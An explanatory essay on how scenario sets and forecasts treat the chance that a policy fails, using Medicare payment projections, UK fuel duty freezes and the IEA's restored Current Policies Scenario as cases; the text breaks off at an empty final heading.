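# How Scenario Sets and Forecasts Treat the Possibility That a Policy Fails

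## Scenarios, forecasts and what it means for a policy to fail

People who plan for health spending, energy, the climate or artificial intelligence (AI) use both scenarios and forecasts to describe the future. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability. Publishers often issue several together, as a scenario set, to cover a range of futures. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or a central estimate. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome assuming another event occurs. "Emissions will probably fall by a fifth by 2040" is a forecast. "If parliament passes the carbon tax, there is a 70% chance that emissions fall by a fifth" is a conditional forecast, and it leaves open whether parliament will pass the tax. A scenario might describe the country in 2040 with the tax in force, including the fuels people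 burn, the prices they pay and who objects to the tax.

Many scenarios include a policy that could fail. A government may never adopt the policy, or may delay, weaken or repeal it. People may evade it, or they may comply with it and it may still have no effect. A large share of published scenarios leave out these possibilities, and readers then mistake a description of what happens if the policy works for a forecast.

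People have long confused scenarios with forecasts, and those who developed the scenario method warned against it. The word "scenario" comes from film and theatre, where it means a brief outline of a story. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* (2007), a government review of scenario practice, analysts at the RAND Corporation borrowed the word for exercises in which participants responded to an invented international crisis. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell later brought scenarios into corporate planning. Peter Schwartz, a leading exponent of the Shell approach, judged a scenario by whether it improved present decisions. In a National Academies account of his views, he recalled an oil company that asked in the 1980s whether there was a scenario in which the cold war ended. He concluded that there was, and the company changed its behaviour. The exercise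 could be useful without anyone believing that the cold war would end.

Usage varies, but the U.S. Climate Change Science Program found that writers tend to use "prediction" and "forecast" for their most confident statements, "projection" for less confident ones that may depend on stated assumptions, and "scenario" for the least confident. Scenario developers must still think a scenario likely enough to be worth a busy person's time, but that requires much less confidence than a forecast does.

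### Kinds of scenario

IPBES (2016), the intergovernmental platform that assesses research on biodiversity, sorts scenarios by purpose. An exploratory scenario describes where one plausible course of driving forces such as population, technology and politics could lead. It treats government action as an uncertainty that can vary between scenarios. A target-seeking scenario starts from an agreed goal and works backwards to a path that reaches it, so it assumes that governments do whatever the goal requires. A policy-screening scenario estimates how a particular policy would change the future, assuming that the government adopts the policy and carries it out. The examples in IPBES's *Policy-screening (ex-ante) scenarios* include studies of hydropower dams on the Mekong and of how biofuel policies affect land use.

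Target-seeking and policy-screening scenarios are therefore usually policy-success scenarios, in which the government adopts a named policy, people obey it, it lasts, and it works as intended. Analysts assume this more from habit than necessity, since they could screen a policy at 60% compliance as easily as at 100%. IPBES's *Scenarios* also describes retrospective evaluation, which compares what an existing policy achieved with the path that would have met its target, and so measures failure only after it has happened.

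### What a success-only scenario is good for

In backcasting, analysts choose a desirable future and try to build paths to it from the present. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program describes the method's purpose as finding out whether the target is feasible and what costs, trade-offs and conditions come with it. For example, backcasting might show that every path to a climate goal requires building power stations at three times the fastest rate on record. That is useful to know regardless of how likely governments are to try.

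Writing a plan out as a scenario also shows whether its parts are consistent. *Global-Change Scenarios* mentions an ordinary mistake in which a team sets a region's population and total output for the final year without checking what growth in output per head the two figures imply. A worse mistake is to include a large new stock of machinery and buildings in a few decades' time but none of the investment needed to create it. A plan with this kind of inconsistency fails even if everybody complies, so it makes sense to check for inconsistencies before asking about noncompliance.

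People who build a path to a goal generally want to reach it, and the U.S. Climate Change Science Program warns that they may be biased, consciously or unconsciously, towards making the goal look easy to reach. It cites Japan's war games of the Battle of Midway as a striking example.

Experts who reviewed a draft of the American report *Global-Change Scenarios* in 2006 disagreed with its author team about how much a feasible path tells us about what will happen. John Robinson argued that calling a course of action feasible is a different claim from calling it likely, and a more fruitful one for scenario work. The author team replied that it could not see the difference, because it considered "feasible" and "plausible" to be other words for subjective probability. On policy, Robinson's position seems stronger. A legislature can have the money and the legal power to pass a measure and still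 be very unlikely to pass it. A policy-success scenario can establish that the legislature has the money and the power, but it gives no evidence about how the legislature will vote.

### Three ways in which such a set can mislead

**The failure path is missing.** A set may run from a "low" to a "high" case while every scenario in it assumes that the policy holds. The spread then reflects uncertainty about, say, economic growth or the price of technology, but not about the policy. The set's range is too narrow because it lacks a policy-failure branch, a path on which the policy fails in a stated way at a stated time. *Global-Change Scenarios* lists among the common pitfalls the belief that a set's range covers everything that can happen. It advises against assuming that a policy will succeed once a government has adopted it, and recommends asking what follows if the country just meets the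 target, misses it by a given amount or beats it.

Scenario makers leave out some bad outcomes for political reasons. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. In his review of the American draft, Granger Morgan complained that the IPCC had ignored outcomes at least as plausible as the ones it considered, such as nuclear war, massive pandemics or the economic collapse of parts of the developing world. He said this was because governments and other participants found such futures unacceptable. The drafting team thought its draft was already critical enough, but it did not dispute that the IPCC had left these outcomes out. In all 40 scenarios, even the poorest regions ended with real incomes well above $5,000 per person. The team attributed this to instructions that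 the IPCC's writers had received after complaints about an earlier set of scenarios.

The problem is wider than one exercise. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of research on how scenarios perform, describes a comparison of 22 scenario studies. Eleven contained some surprise or discontinuity, but none of those that relied on formal models did. The review also cites work suggesting that managers may reject a scenario if it shows a threat they have no viable way to respond to. This evidence isn't specifically about policy failure, but a failed policy is a discontinuity, and often an unwelcome one to the body that pays for the study, so the same pressures probably apply.

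**The condition drops out when somebody quotes the result.** An analyst writes that the outcome will be 10 if the policy works; the headline gives the outcome as 10. Suppose the number measures some harm, that it comes to 10 if the policy works and 30 if it fails, and that the chance of failure is 40%. The expected outcome is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18.

The figure of 10 is still correct if the policy succeeds, and it is still the single most likely result. It is no longer a fair headline, because it is 8 below the expected outcome, and in this example the harm can exceed 10 but can't fall below it. For any chance of failure *p*, the expected outcome is 10 + 20*p*, which equals 10 only when failure is impossible. The figure of 18 is also limited, because neither branch produces it. Somebody deciding how much to hold in reserve also needs to know that there is a 40% chance that the harm will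 be 30.

*Global-Change Scenarios* describes a similar case in the long debate over the ozone layer. Until the early 1980s, scientists calculated future ozone loss by assuming that emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, would stay constant forever. This convention made models easier to compare and was not meant to be realistic, but people frequently mistook the results for realistic projections. World CFC production had fallen by nearly a third in the late 1970s, partly because of regulation, and many argued that further limits were unnecessary. In 1983, production began to grow sharply again. A scientific assessment the next year showed that the results depended heavily on the assumption of constant emissions. With constant CFC emissions, the models projected only very small ozone losses across a wide range of assumptions about other gases, but with growth above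 about 1% a year they projected large losses. The finding helped break a deadlock in the international negotiations, which in 1987 produced the Montreal Protocol and a 50% cut in CFCs.

**Many readers treat scenarios as equally likely.** When a scenario set comes without probabilities, people who need them make them up. *Global-Change Scenarios* found that many users of the IPCC's 2000 scenarios did so by counting scenarios or by spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. They did this even though the IPCC's writers had described their six main scenarios as "equally sound" and expressly denied that this meant equally likely.

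Counting scenarios is an unreliable way to estimate the chance that a policy fails, because the result depends on how many variants of each outcome the set includes. If a set contains three variants of success, each with an outcome of 10, and one failure with an outcome of 30, a reader who treats the scenarios as equally likely will put the chance of failure at 25% and the expected outcome at 15. Without two of the success variants, the same reader would arrive at 50% and 20, although the policy is no more likely to fail. When a set has three scenarios, readers are apt to treat the middle one as a forecast, so many developers prefer an even number. Scenario makers have long disagreed about whether publishers should attach probabilities themselves.

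### Baselines, and a circle that reviewers noticed

To say what a policy achieves, an analyst has to compare it with something. That something is the baseline, the path against which one measures the policy's effect. Three kinds are common:

- A no-policy baseline assumes that governments take no action on the problem.
- A current-policy baseline assumes that they carry out the measures already in force and add none.
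- An announced-policy baseline assumes that they also deliver what they have promised and not yet enacted.

The choice of baseline matters because the same measure looks more effective against a world with no policy than against one that already has several. Definitions can also combine different kinds of baseline. The IPCC (2014) glossary allows a baseline to include policies that are in force, legislated or planned, and describes baselines as counterfactual constructions, not predictions.

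Several of the 2006 reviewers thought that the no-policy baseline had a deeper problem. Frans Berkhout saw it as circular. A baseline without policy describes a world that does not exist, he argued, since the European Union was already putting a range of climate policies into effect. But if the baseline includes some policy, that policy may itself have come from earlier scenario analysis, so the baseline already contains part of what is being studied. Ged Davis, who had taken part in the IPCC exercise, called the no-policy condition one of its great weaknesses. He had argued against it and learned that it was part of the mandate. He thought it did the most damage to the scenarios with the highest emissions, because readers had to believe that the world would turn back to coal for decades and that no government would react. Robinson went further and denied that a scenario without policy could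 exist, since some policies are explicit, some are implicit, and some the makers exclude on purpose.

The author team granted part of this. It replied that a no-policy baseline in a world full of policies assumes something very unlikely or plainly false, but that this is a simple fault and not a logical one. The finished report, *Global-Change Scenarios*, addresses the circularity by asking who will use the scenario. A port authority planning sea walls has no say over world emissions, so its scenarios should include whatever range of climate policy looks plausible. That may justify leaving out the most extreme emissions, since visible damage would create pressure to act, although this pressure may not reduce emissions if the measures lack support or do not work. Scenarios for ministers deciding on climate policy should instead cover every level of effort they might consider, including no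 further action and the reversal of earlier measures. Otherwise, a set that leaves out high emissions because it assumes strict controls could persuade ministers that strict controls are unnecessary.

This works for a choice that the user is about to make, but less well for choices that belong to later governments, which today's ministers can influence but cannot bind. One of the report's two suggestions for those choices is to treat them as uncertainties, with different outcomes in different scenarios. However, the report's preferred baseline assumes that governments sustain the policies they have already adopted or committed to, with "reasonable assumptions about implementation and compliance". That makes the baseline a policy-success scenario for every existing law.

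## Medicare projections and the payment cuts that Congress may not keep

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Each year its Trustees, at present four senior federal officials, publish an official baseline that projects the programme's finances for the next 75 years. The baseline assumes that Medicare will pay hospitals and doctors exactly what the law prescribes. For most services, the law makes payments grow more slowly than the cost of providing care, indefinitely. Medicare's actuaries doubt that Congress will let this continue for decades, and every year since 2010 they have published a second projection in which the payment limits are gradually relaxed.

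### Why the Trustees assume that the law holds

According to the Medicare Boards of Trustees' *2026 Annual Report of the Boards of Trustees* (2026), the Social Security Act requires the Trustees to judge whether the financing in current law will cover the benefits in current law. They could not do that if they also guessed at new laws in their projection. Projecting from current law also makes it easier to see what a new bill would cost. If the official baseline already included higher fees for doctors, a bill to raise the fees would appear to cost nothing.

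The Trustees make two exceptions. Once the trust fund for hospital care runs out, the law allows Medicare to pay hospitals only what comes in. The Trustees ignore this automatic cut because it would remove the deficit they have to report from the projection. They also leave out a 2020 rule on rebates from drug manufacturers. The rule was due to take effect in January 2022 but was first postponed by a year. Congress then delayed it three more times, most recently until 2032, and the Trustees now consider its prospects highly uncertain.

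The rebate rule is an exception, because the Trustees considered its record of delay and dropped it from the projection. They also doubt that the payment limits will last, but they keep those in and advise readers to treat the results as the outcome "if the required cost-reduction provisions can be sustained".

### The formula that Congress kept overriding

Doubts that Congress will keep the payment cuts come from experience with the sustainable growth rate (SGR), a formula for doctors' fees that Congress enacted in 1997. It set a target for Medicare's spending on physicians' services that rose roughly in line with the economy. When spending exceeded the target, the formula cut the fee for every service to bring the total back down. Congress let a cut take effect in 2002, then passed a series of short-term laws to block later cuts. Most of these laws did not change the target, so the excess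 carried over and the next scheduled cut was larger. Current-law projections in those years had to include a steep fall in fees, even though Congress repeatedly blocked such cuts.

In 2015 Congress repealed the formula, which ended the sudden cuts, and wrote yearly fee increases into law instead. From 2028, fees will rise by 0.75% a year for doctors in certain alternative payment schemes and by 0.25% for all others. The Trustees expect doctors' costs to rise by 2.05% a year. At that rate, a fee that starts equal to a doctor's costs and grows by 0.25% a year would be about 16% below them after ten years and 36% below after 25. The Trustees think future legislation will "almost certainly" have to deal with the growing gap between fees and costs.

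Congress has already made small adjustments. It raised fees by 3.75% in 2021, let most of that increase lapse over the next four years, and then gave most doctors a 2.76% increase for 2026, to be followed by a 2.20% cut in 2027. These changes have softened the policy but not stopped it. Medicare's payments to doctors fell from about 82% of what private insurers paid in 2011 to 68% in 2024.

### What gives way in the actuaries' alternative

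The latest version of the second projection is in *Projected Medicare Expenditures under an Illustrative Scenario with Alternative Payment Updates* (Shatto and Clemens, 2026), a memorandum that Medicare's Office of the Actuary issued in June with the Trustees' report. The projection changes only the rates that Medicare pays. Enrolment and the programme's tax income stay practically the same. Spending on the separate drug benefit does too, because the actuaries see no similar bias in the drug projections.

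The larger change applies to hospitals, nursing facilities and most other providers apart from doctors. Medicare bases their yearly payment increase on the rise in the prices of what they buy, such as labor, equipment and heating. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, it then subtracts the growth of productivity in the whole economy, averaged over ten years. The reasoning is that a hospital that treats more patients with the same staff and equipment can absorb part of the rise in its costs. This works if hospital productivity grows as fast as productivity in the whole economy. The Trustees expect the latter to grow by about 1.0% a year in the long run, but hospital productivity has recently grown by about 0.4% a year, and by almost nothing over longer periods. The actuaries estimate that productivity growth is close to zero for nursing facilities and home health agencies.

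They attribute the difference to Baumol's cost disease, the economist William Baumol's idea that it is hard to raise productivity in services that depend on people's time. A factory can install faster machines, but a nurse can't wash twice as many patients an hour without giving them worse care. Even 0.4% may be too high, since by one official measure that the actuaries cite, productivity in hospitals and residential care fell by 0.6% a year between 1987 and 2022.

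In the alternative, the subtraction shrinks from 1.0% to 0.4%. With input prices rising at 3.2% a year, payments grow as follows:

- Current law: 3.2% − 1.0% = 2.2% a year
- Alternative: 3.2% − 0.4% = 2.8% a year

The actuaries assume that private insurers' payments will also grow by 2.8%. A gap of 0.6 points looks harmless in any one year, but it compounds. In 2025 Medicare paid hospitals about 55% of the private rate for inpatient care. After another 75 years under current law the ratio would be roughly

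0.55 × (1.022 / 1.028)^75 ≈ 0.35,

which is close to the 36% that Shatto and Clemens report.

For doctors, the alternative replaces the increases of 0.25% and 0.75% with 2.05%, the expected growth of an index of their costs. Under current law, Medicare's fees would fall to 23% of private rates by 2100. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pays about 52% of private rates today, and the actuaries think its low fees already make it harder for patients to find a doctor.

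### A probability inside a single path

Both changes phase in gradually from 2028 to 2042. Shatto and Clemens explain that the gradual transition represents a growing chance, year by year, that Congress will have changed the law, and that they are not predicting when it will do so.

Suppose, for illustration, that the transition runs evenly, so that in 2035 it is halfway through and the subtraction for hospitals stands at 0.7%. Nobody has to believe that Congress will pass a law with 0.7% in it. The same figure results from an even chance that the full subtraction still applies and an even chance that Congress has replaced it:

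0.5 × 1.0% + 0.5 × 0.4% = 0.7%.

On this reading, the path contains a branch weight (the probability given to one branch) that rises from 0 before 2028 to 1 in 2042.

This is a compact way to allow for failure without claiming to know the year, but it loses information. In 2035 hospitals will face one rule or the other, so the smooth line describes a year that won't occur. An official planning a budget can't tell from it how likely an override is or how large the resulting jump would be. Nobody could check the forecast afterwards either. If Congress suspended the subtraction in 2034, it would be unclear whether the actuaries had been right, early or late. A separate failure path with a hazard rate, the yearly chance that a surviving policy collapses, would avoid these problems.

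By the actuaries' explanation, the alternative's figures for the years before 2042 already include a discount for the possibility that the law holds. A reader who gave the alternative a 60% chance and current law 40%, then averaged the two, would count that possibility twice in those years.

After 2042 the path has the opposite problem, because it leaves no chance that the limits survive. The actuaries themselves see only a "strong likelihood" that the limits will prove unachievable in the long run, and they allow that providers might find new ways to use technology or that new payment methods might lower costs. They also call the alternative one possibility among many. The failure it depicts is fairly mild, because payments start growing again without making up for what providers have lost by then.

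### What changes in the numbers

Total Medicare spending, as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), comes out as follows in the two projections:

| Year | Current law | Alternative | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 0.00 |
| 2030 | 4.84 | 4.85 | 0.01 |
| 2040 | 6.10 | 6.25 | 0.15 |
| 2050 | 6.53 | 6.97 | 0.44 |
| 2070 | 7.22 | 8.35 | 1.13 |
| 2100 | 7.53 | 9.79 | 2.26 |

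Projected Medicare spending under the alternative is nearly the same as under current law in 2030, but 30% higher by 2100. Under current law, spending levels off at about 7.5% of GDP in the last quarter of the century, because the compounding limits on payment offset the ageing of the population and the growing use of care. It does not level off under the alternative. The projected stability therefore depends on the payment limits, which are the provisions that the actuaries trust least.

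The hospital trust fund shows the same effect. Its 75-year deficit, the average shortfall as a share of the wages that Medicare taxes, is 0.56% under current law and 1.38% under the alternative. Munnell (2026) calculates in *Medicare Finances* that Congress could close the smaller deficit by raising the payroll tax from 2.9% to 3.46%. By the same arithmetic, closing the larger one would require a rate of about 4.28%. Over the next 25 years, the deficits are 0.62% under current law and 0.74% under the alternative, so the longer projection makes the fund look slightly healthier if the law holds and much weaker if it doesn't.

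The best-known number in the Trustees' report is the year the hospital fund runs out, which is 2033 in both the current-law and alternative projections. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare* (2026) explains that the dates match because a change phased in from 2028 to 2042 has little effect until after 2030. The difference appears after the fund runs out. In 2100, its income would cover 93% of its costs under current law and 62% under the alternative. Munnell complains that commentators fixate on the exhaustion date, and it is the wrong figure to watch for anyone worried about policy failure.

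The projected insolvency date has a poor record as a forecast. The Trustees first projected insolvency in 1970, for 1972, and have given a new date in most reports since, but the fund has never run out of money. Congress has repeatedly postponed insolvency by raising payroll taxes or slowing the growth of spending. One of the larger postponements, from 2017 to 2029, came between the 2009 and 2010 reports, after Congress passed the law that introduced the productivity subtraction. Current law has therefore been a poor guide in both directions, since Congress has cancelled cuts to doctors' fees and has also passed measures to keep the fund solvent that the projections leave out.

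### Signs that the limits are holding

Congress has left that subtraction in force since 2012. From 2012 to 2025, Medicare's prices for hospital care rose by 28%, while the prices of what hospitals buy rose by 48% and private insurers' payments by 59%. Someone extrapolating from the SGR would have expected Congress to override the subtraction by now. One plausible reason it hasn't is that the SGR would have made a large cut on a known date, which doctors could campaign against, whereas the subtraction reduces payment increases a little each year and needs no vote.

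Patients don't seem to have lost access to doctors so far. In a 2024 survey by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, people on Medicare reported access to clinicians as good as that of privately insured people, and in most cases better. The commission also found that about as many clinicians accept Medicare as accept private insurance, although it worries that low fee increases will make rising costs hard to absorb.

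Hospitals' average margin on Medicare patients fell from −5.8% in 2011 to −12.0% in 2024, when about three-quarters of hospitals lost money on Medicare inpatients. The actuaries' simulations suggest that by 2040 nearly 90% would have negative Medicare margins and about a third would lose money overall. Over fourteen years, Medicare payments slipped from 68% to 55% of private rates. That record is evidence against an early collapse of the payment cuts, but if the pressure on Congress depends on how far payments have fallen behind, it is limited evidence about what Congress would do at 36%.

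A technical panel that reviewed the Trustees' methods in 2016 and 2017 reached a similar position. It considered the alternative's end point reasonable but recommended a later transition, and the Trustees' reports have followed this advice since 2018. Moving the expected failure later is sensible when a policy remains in force past the date a forecaster expected it to weaken. But if forecasters did this indefinitely, the failure path would be impossible to refute. Stating a yearly probability of failure would make the revisions easier to judge.

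Munnell compared seventeen years of current-law projections with the alternative projections, which assume that the payment cuts fail, and found that the two had converged. The current-law figures stayed within a narrow band while the alternative figures fell noticeably, and the gap has settled at roughly 2% of GDP. Anyone who took the 2010 alternative as a forecast would have started with a number that the actuaries now consider too high. The alternative projections also depend on assumptions about health costs in general, and those assumptions can be wrong whatever Congress does.

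### UK fuel duty

British forecasters face the same problem with the tax on petrol and diesel. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK's official fiscal forecasts, must by law base them on current government policy. For most of this century that policy has been to raise fuel duty each year in line with the retail prices index, a measure of inflation, but governments have kept cancelling the rise. The OBR's *Fuel duty rates and policy risks to our forecast* describes how ministers postponed the January 2012 increase to August 2012 and then to January 2013, before cancelling it. By the end of the 2010–15 parliament, according to the OBR's *The indexation of excise and environmental duties in our forecast*, the main rate was about 20% below the path assumed in June 2010.

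The pattern continued in 2026. The government had announced in November 2025 that it would reverse a "temporary" fuel duty cut of 5p a litre, made in March 2022, in three steps between September 2026 and March 2027. The RAC Foundation's *Fuel duty rise postponed* (2026) reports that the prime minister postponed the first step in May. The October Budget then extended the freeze until July 2027, when the whole 5p is supposed to return, followed by increases in line with inflation. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with that Budget, estimates that the freezes and the cut cost £139 billion in total between 2010-11 and 2027-28, measured against the stated policy. The rate has not gone up since 2011-12, and revenue has consistently fallen short of forecast.

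The OBR handles the likely failure differently from Medicare's actuaries. Its central forecast keeps the planned rises, and it separately reports the result if the rate stays frozen throughout. Receipts would then be about £4 billion a year lower on average from 2027-28 to 2031-32. The government has promised to cover its day-to-day spending from revenue by 2029-30, and its margin for meeting that target in that year would shrink from £14.5 billion to £10.2 billion. This policy-failure branch is easier to interpret than a blended path because it has one named condition and its own result.

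It has no probability, however. The OBR puts the chance of meeting the target at 56%, but this is conditional on a central forecast in which fuel duty goes up as planned, and no government has raised it for fifteen years. The freeze would probably lower the figure by only a point or two, since the OBR gave 55% for a margin of £12.5 billion before it added the Budget's measures.

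## The International Energy Agency's Current Policies Scenario, dropped in 2020 and restored in 2025

Medicare's actuaries start from a law and estimate what would happen if Congress dropped it. Energy analysts must first decide whether to count policies that are not yet law, because governments announce many policies years before enacting them and never enact some of them. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its members on energy, has changed how it handles this. Through 2019, its yearly *World Energy Outlook* regularly included a Current Policies Scenario, which counted only policies already in force. The next five editions left it out. The 2025 edition restored the scenario, in which oil demand keeps growing until 2050.

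### Which policies each scenario counts

The scenarios in the 2025 edition start from the same data and assume the same population and economic growth. In the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), Tim Gould, the agency's chief energy economist, explains how they differ.

The Current Policies Scenario includes only measures written into existing laws and regulations. According to the IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025), it excludes any further change, even one that a government has announced. The Stated Policies Scenario adds measures that governments have formally proposed but not yet adopted, along with the intentions in official strategy documents. It does not assume that countries meet their pledges under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario is designed to meet a target of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

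Current Policies and Stated Policies also treat expiring policies differently. Japan's standards aim to cut the fuel use of new cars to about 4 litres per 100 km by 2030, and both scenarios assume that Japan meets this target. After 2030, fuel use stays at that level in Current Policies but falls to about 3 litres by 2050 in Stated Policies. Current Policies therefore assumes more policy support than a strict current-law projection, in which a standard or subsidy would end on the date written in the law.

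Stated Policies also takes into account governments' plans to weaken their policies. Gould's commentary mentions plans to lower efficiency standards or withdraw support for a technology. If a government has announced a repeal but not yet passed it, the definitions imply that its policies are stronger under Current Policies than under Stated Policies, which is the reverse of the order the names suggest.

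The Current Policies Scenario thus models one kind of policy failure, in which governments never adopt the policies they have announced. It assumes that laws already in force succeed.

### Why the agency dropped the scenario and why it returned

In 2020 the agency said it was hard to imagine a "business as-usual" approach prevailing during the pandemic, according to a Carbon Brief article reposted by the Middleboro Review (2020). Five years later Gould gave a similar account, citing turmoil in energy markets and rapid changes in policy.

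That was as good a reason to doubt that governments would carry out their plans as to doubt that policies would stay frozen, but the replacement scenarios did little to cover the possibility that plans would fail. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* included a Delayed Recovery Scenario, with a longer pandemic and a global economy almost 10% smaller in 2040, but it kept the initial policy assumptions of the Stated Policies Scenario. From 2021 the agency also published an Announced Pledges Scenario, in which countries meet all their energy and climate targets in full and on time. It left that scenario out in 2025 because many countries had not yet submitted their new targets.

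The agency says it restored the Current Policies Scenario because there is "merit in revisiting" it now that the world has passed through the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This explains why the 2020 objection no longer applied, but not what the scenario is for.

Evans and Nam (2025) offered another explanation in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief. They reported that the scenario returned after heavy pressure from the United States, which provides 14% of the agency's budget, and cited a July 2025 Politico report of a "ratcheted-up US pressure campaign". Bousso (2025) took a similar view in his Reuters column, *IEA's bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump*. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that welcomed the change, credited the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, with forcing it. The pressure is well documented,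 but the agreement between these sources does not prove that it caused the change, because one side wanted to discredit the scenario and the other wanted to claim a victory.

The criticism also began before Donald Trump returned to office. In February 2024 Bob McNally, an energy consultant and former White House adviser, called on the agency's members to restore its credibility. Bordoff (2024), who shared McNally's article, saw reasons to criticise the agency but thought McNally went too far. A Senate Energy Committee document complained that the Stated Policies "baseline" had oil and gas demand peaking before 2030, which no other credible modeller's "business as usual" scenario did. Whatever the motive behind it, that complaint identified a real problem, because the agency's lowest-policy scenario at the time already included plans that governments had not adopted.

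### What the restored scenario changed

Most of the figures below come from the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the summary of the 2025 edition. The warming figures come from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025).

| | Current Policies | Stated Policies | Net Zero by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil demand | Rises to 113 million barrels a day in 2050 | Levels off around 2030 at 102 million, then slowly declines | Falls |
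| Natural gas demand | Grows until 2050 | Grows into the 2030s | Falls |
| Total energy demand, change to 2035 | +15% | +8% | Falls |
| Electric share of new car sales | Levels off at about 40% after 2035 | Above 50% by 2035 | Rises much faster |
| Warming | Almost 3°C by 2100 | About 2.5°C by 2100 | Peaks at about 1.65°C around 2050, then declines slowly |

Coal demand starts to fall before 2030 even under Current Policies. Much of the extra energy in that scenario makes up for less efficient buildings and machines, so it does not mean that people live better. In some cases, slightly higher prices even lead people to drive less.

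The range of published outcomes widened in 2025 mainly because the agency restored Current Policies. In the 2024 edition, the highest of the main scenarios was Stated Policies, which led to 2.4°C of warming. The highest figure in 2025 was 2.9°C, as Evans and Nam report it. Restoring Current Policies accounted for 0.4°C of the increase, and revising Stated Policies accounted for the other 0.1°C.

While the scenario was missing, some readers treated the Stated Policies Scenario as a substitute. In October 2024 Climate Analytics (2024), a research institute, described that scenario's 2.4°C result as warming "under current policies" and compared it with an estimate of 2.7°C from the Climate Action Tracker, which also assesses current policies. Part of the gap may have arisen because the 2.4°C result included plans that governments had not yet adopted.

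With both scenarios available in 2025, publications differed in which one they emphasized. S&P Global gave the 15% rise in energy demand by 2035 under Current Policies before the 8% rise under Stated Policies, while Gas Outlook's *Coal and oil to peak by 2030* took its headline from Stated Policies. According to Dourian, writing for the Arab Gulf States Institute, the scenario with growing oil and gas demand attracted the most comment. The agency had said that none of its scenarios was a forecast, but it gave no probabilities to help readers choose between them.

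### The complaint that no scenario allowed for missed goals

The most detailed criticism of the earlier set came from the National Center for Energy Analytics, founded and directed by Mark Mills. The center is a project of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. The foundation said in *TPPF launches National Center for Energy Analytics* that it created the center to produce "reality-driven" energy research and to correct what it considers misinformation about the energy transition. In 2025 Mills was also a director of Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies oil and gas drillers.

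In January 2025 the center published *Energy Delusions*, which described 23 assumptions in the 2024 Outlook as flawed. Neil Atkinson, a co-author who once headed the agency's oil division, said the report was meant to influence the new Trump administration, according to Reuters (Volcovici, 2025). In its press release, *Veteran energy experts find 23 problematic assumptions within IEA’s World Energy Outlook* (2025), the center distinguished between a forecast and a scenario and said the issue was whether the scenarios were "factually complete".

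A year later the center published a second critique by Atkinson and Sieminski, in *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*. Mills wrote in the foreword that all the projections in the 2024 Outlook assumed that nations would achieve various energy transition goals.

Taken literally, this goes too far. Stated Policies did not assume that countries would meet their climate pledges, and its warming of 2.4°C was well above the Paris goals. The 2024 edition also included several sensitivity cases, in which the IEA varied key influences on oil, gas and electricity demand within Stated Policies.

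A narrower version of the complaint is valid, since no main scenario in the 2024 edition included governments failing to adopt policies they had already developed in detail. The agency does discount stated plans, but it describes the discount as an assessment of "market, infrastructure and financial constraints", which does not cover whether a parliament will pass them. A government that loses an election or its majority can fail to pass even an affordable and technically sound plan.

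The center argues for a complete set of scenarios but then treats one as the likely one. Atkinson and Sieminski call Current Policies a more realistic baseline and conclude that the world will need more fossil fuels for far longer than the agency once suggested. They estimate that if Current Policies is roughly right, the world would need an additional $750 billion invested in oil and gas exploration over ten years. Under Stated Policies, keeping spending at today's level would leave a shortfall of $300 billion. An investor choosing between those amounts needs to know how likely each scenario is.

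As evidence, Atkinson and Sieminski point out that fossil fuels still supplied 80.6% of the world's primary energy in 2024, down from 87% in 2010 and 81.5% in 2023. The decline has been slow, but by these figures it averaged about 0.4 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2023 and reached 0.9 points in 2024. One year proves little, but these figures don't support the idea that change has stalled.

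### The complaint that governments would have to abandon their plans

Evans and Nam argued that Current Policies "effectively" assumes that governments abandon their stated intentions. In their account, Japan and South Korea would fail to implement their latest electricity plans, EU countries would miss their coal phase-out pledges, and Brazil, Turkey and India would fail to introduce their emissions trading schemes as planned. China would drop its provincial targets for clean power, and many countries would stop tightening their efficiency rules for buildings and cars.

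The agency's definition includes no such events. It covers only today's law, and leaving out an unadopted plan doesn't imply anything about what will happen to it. This is a reasonable way to project to 2026 or 2027, since most of the plans could not have had much effect by then. It is harder to justify for a projection to 2050. If a policy due in 2028 still has no effect in 2045, somebody must have abandoned it, blocked it or replaced it with something equally weak. Over that period, Carbon Brief's description is fair, although "abandon" suggests a decision and many plans stall without one.

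The list also shows how much has to go wrong at once. Take ten plans, each with a 70% chance of adoption, and suppose that the outcomes are independent. The chance that all ten fail is

0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006,

or about six in a million. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.7^10, or about 3%, and the most likely result is that seven do. Real plans are not independent, since a recession or a change of policy in Washington can sink several together, so a general failure is much more likely than this calculation suggests. Partial failure is still the ordinary case, and neither scenario represents it well.

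The Australian shareholder advocacy group ACCR (2025) likewise called the assumption implausible and warned investors against treating the scenario as a credible signal. It found that total fossil fuel supply up to 2040 was 11% lower in the 2025 version than in the 2015 version, and 8% lower than in the 2019 version. The projections fell partly because governments kept enacting policies and partly because technology became cheaper, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of policy alone.

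Evans and Nam also compared the scenario to a world in which other countries follow Trump in dismantling their plans to move away from fossil fuels. The comparison fits plans that have only been announced, for which the scenario's assumptions are very pessimistic, but it does not fit rollback, the weakening or repeal of a policy already in force. Current Policies makes the optimistic assumption that every enacted law stays in place, and it even extends laws that would otherwise expire.

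### Slow technology inside a policy scenario

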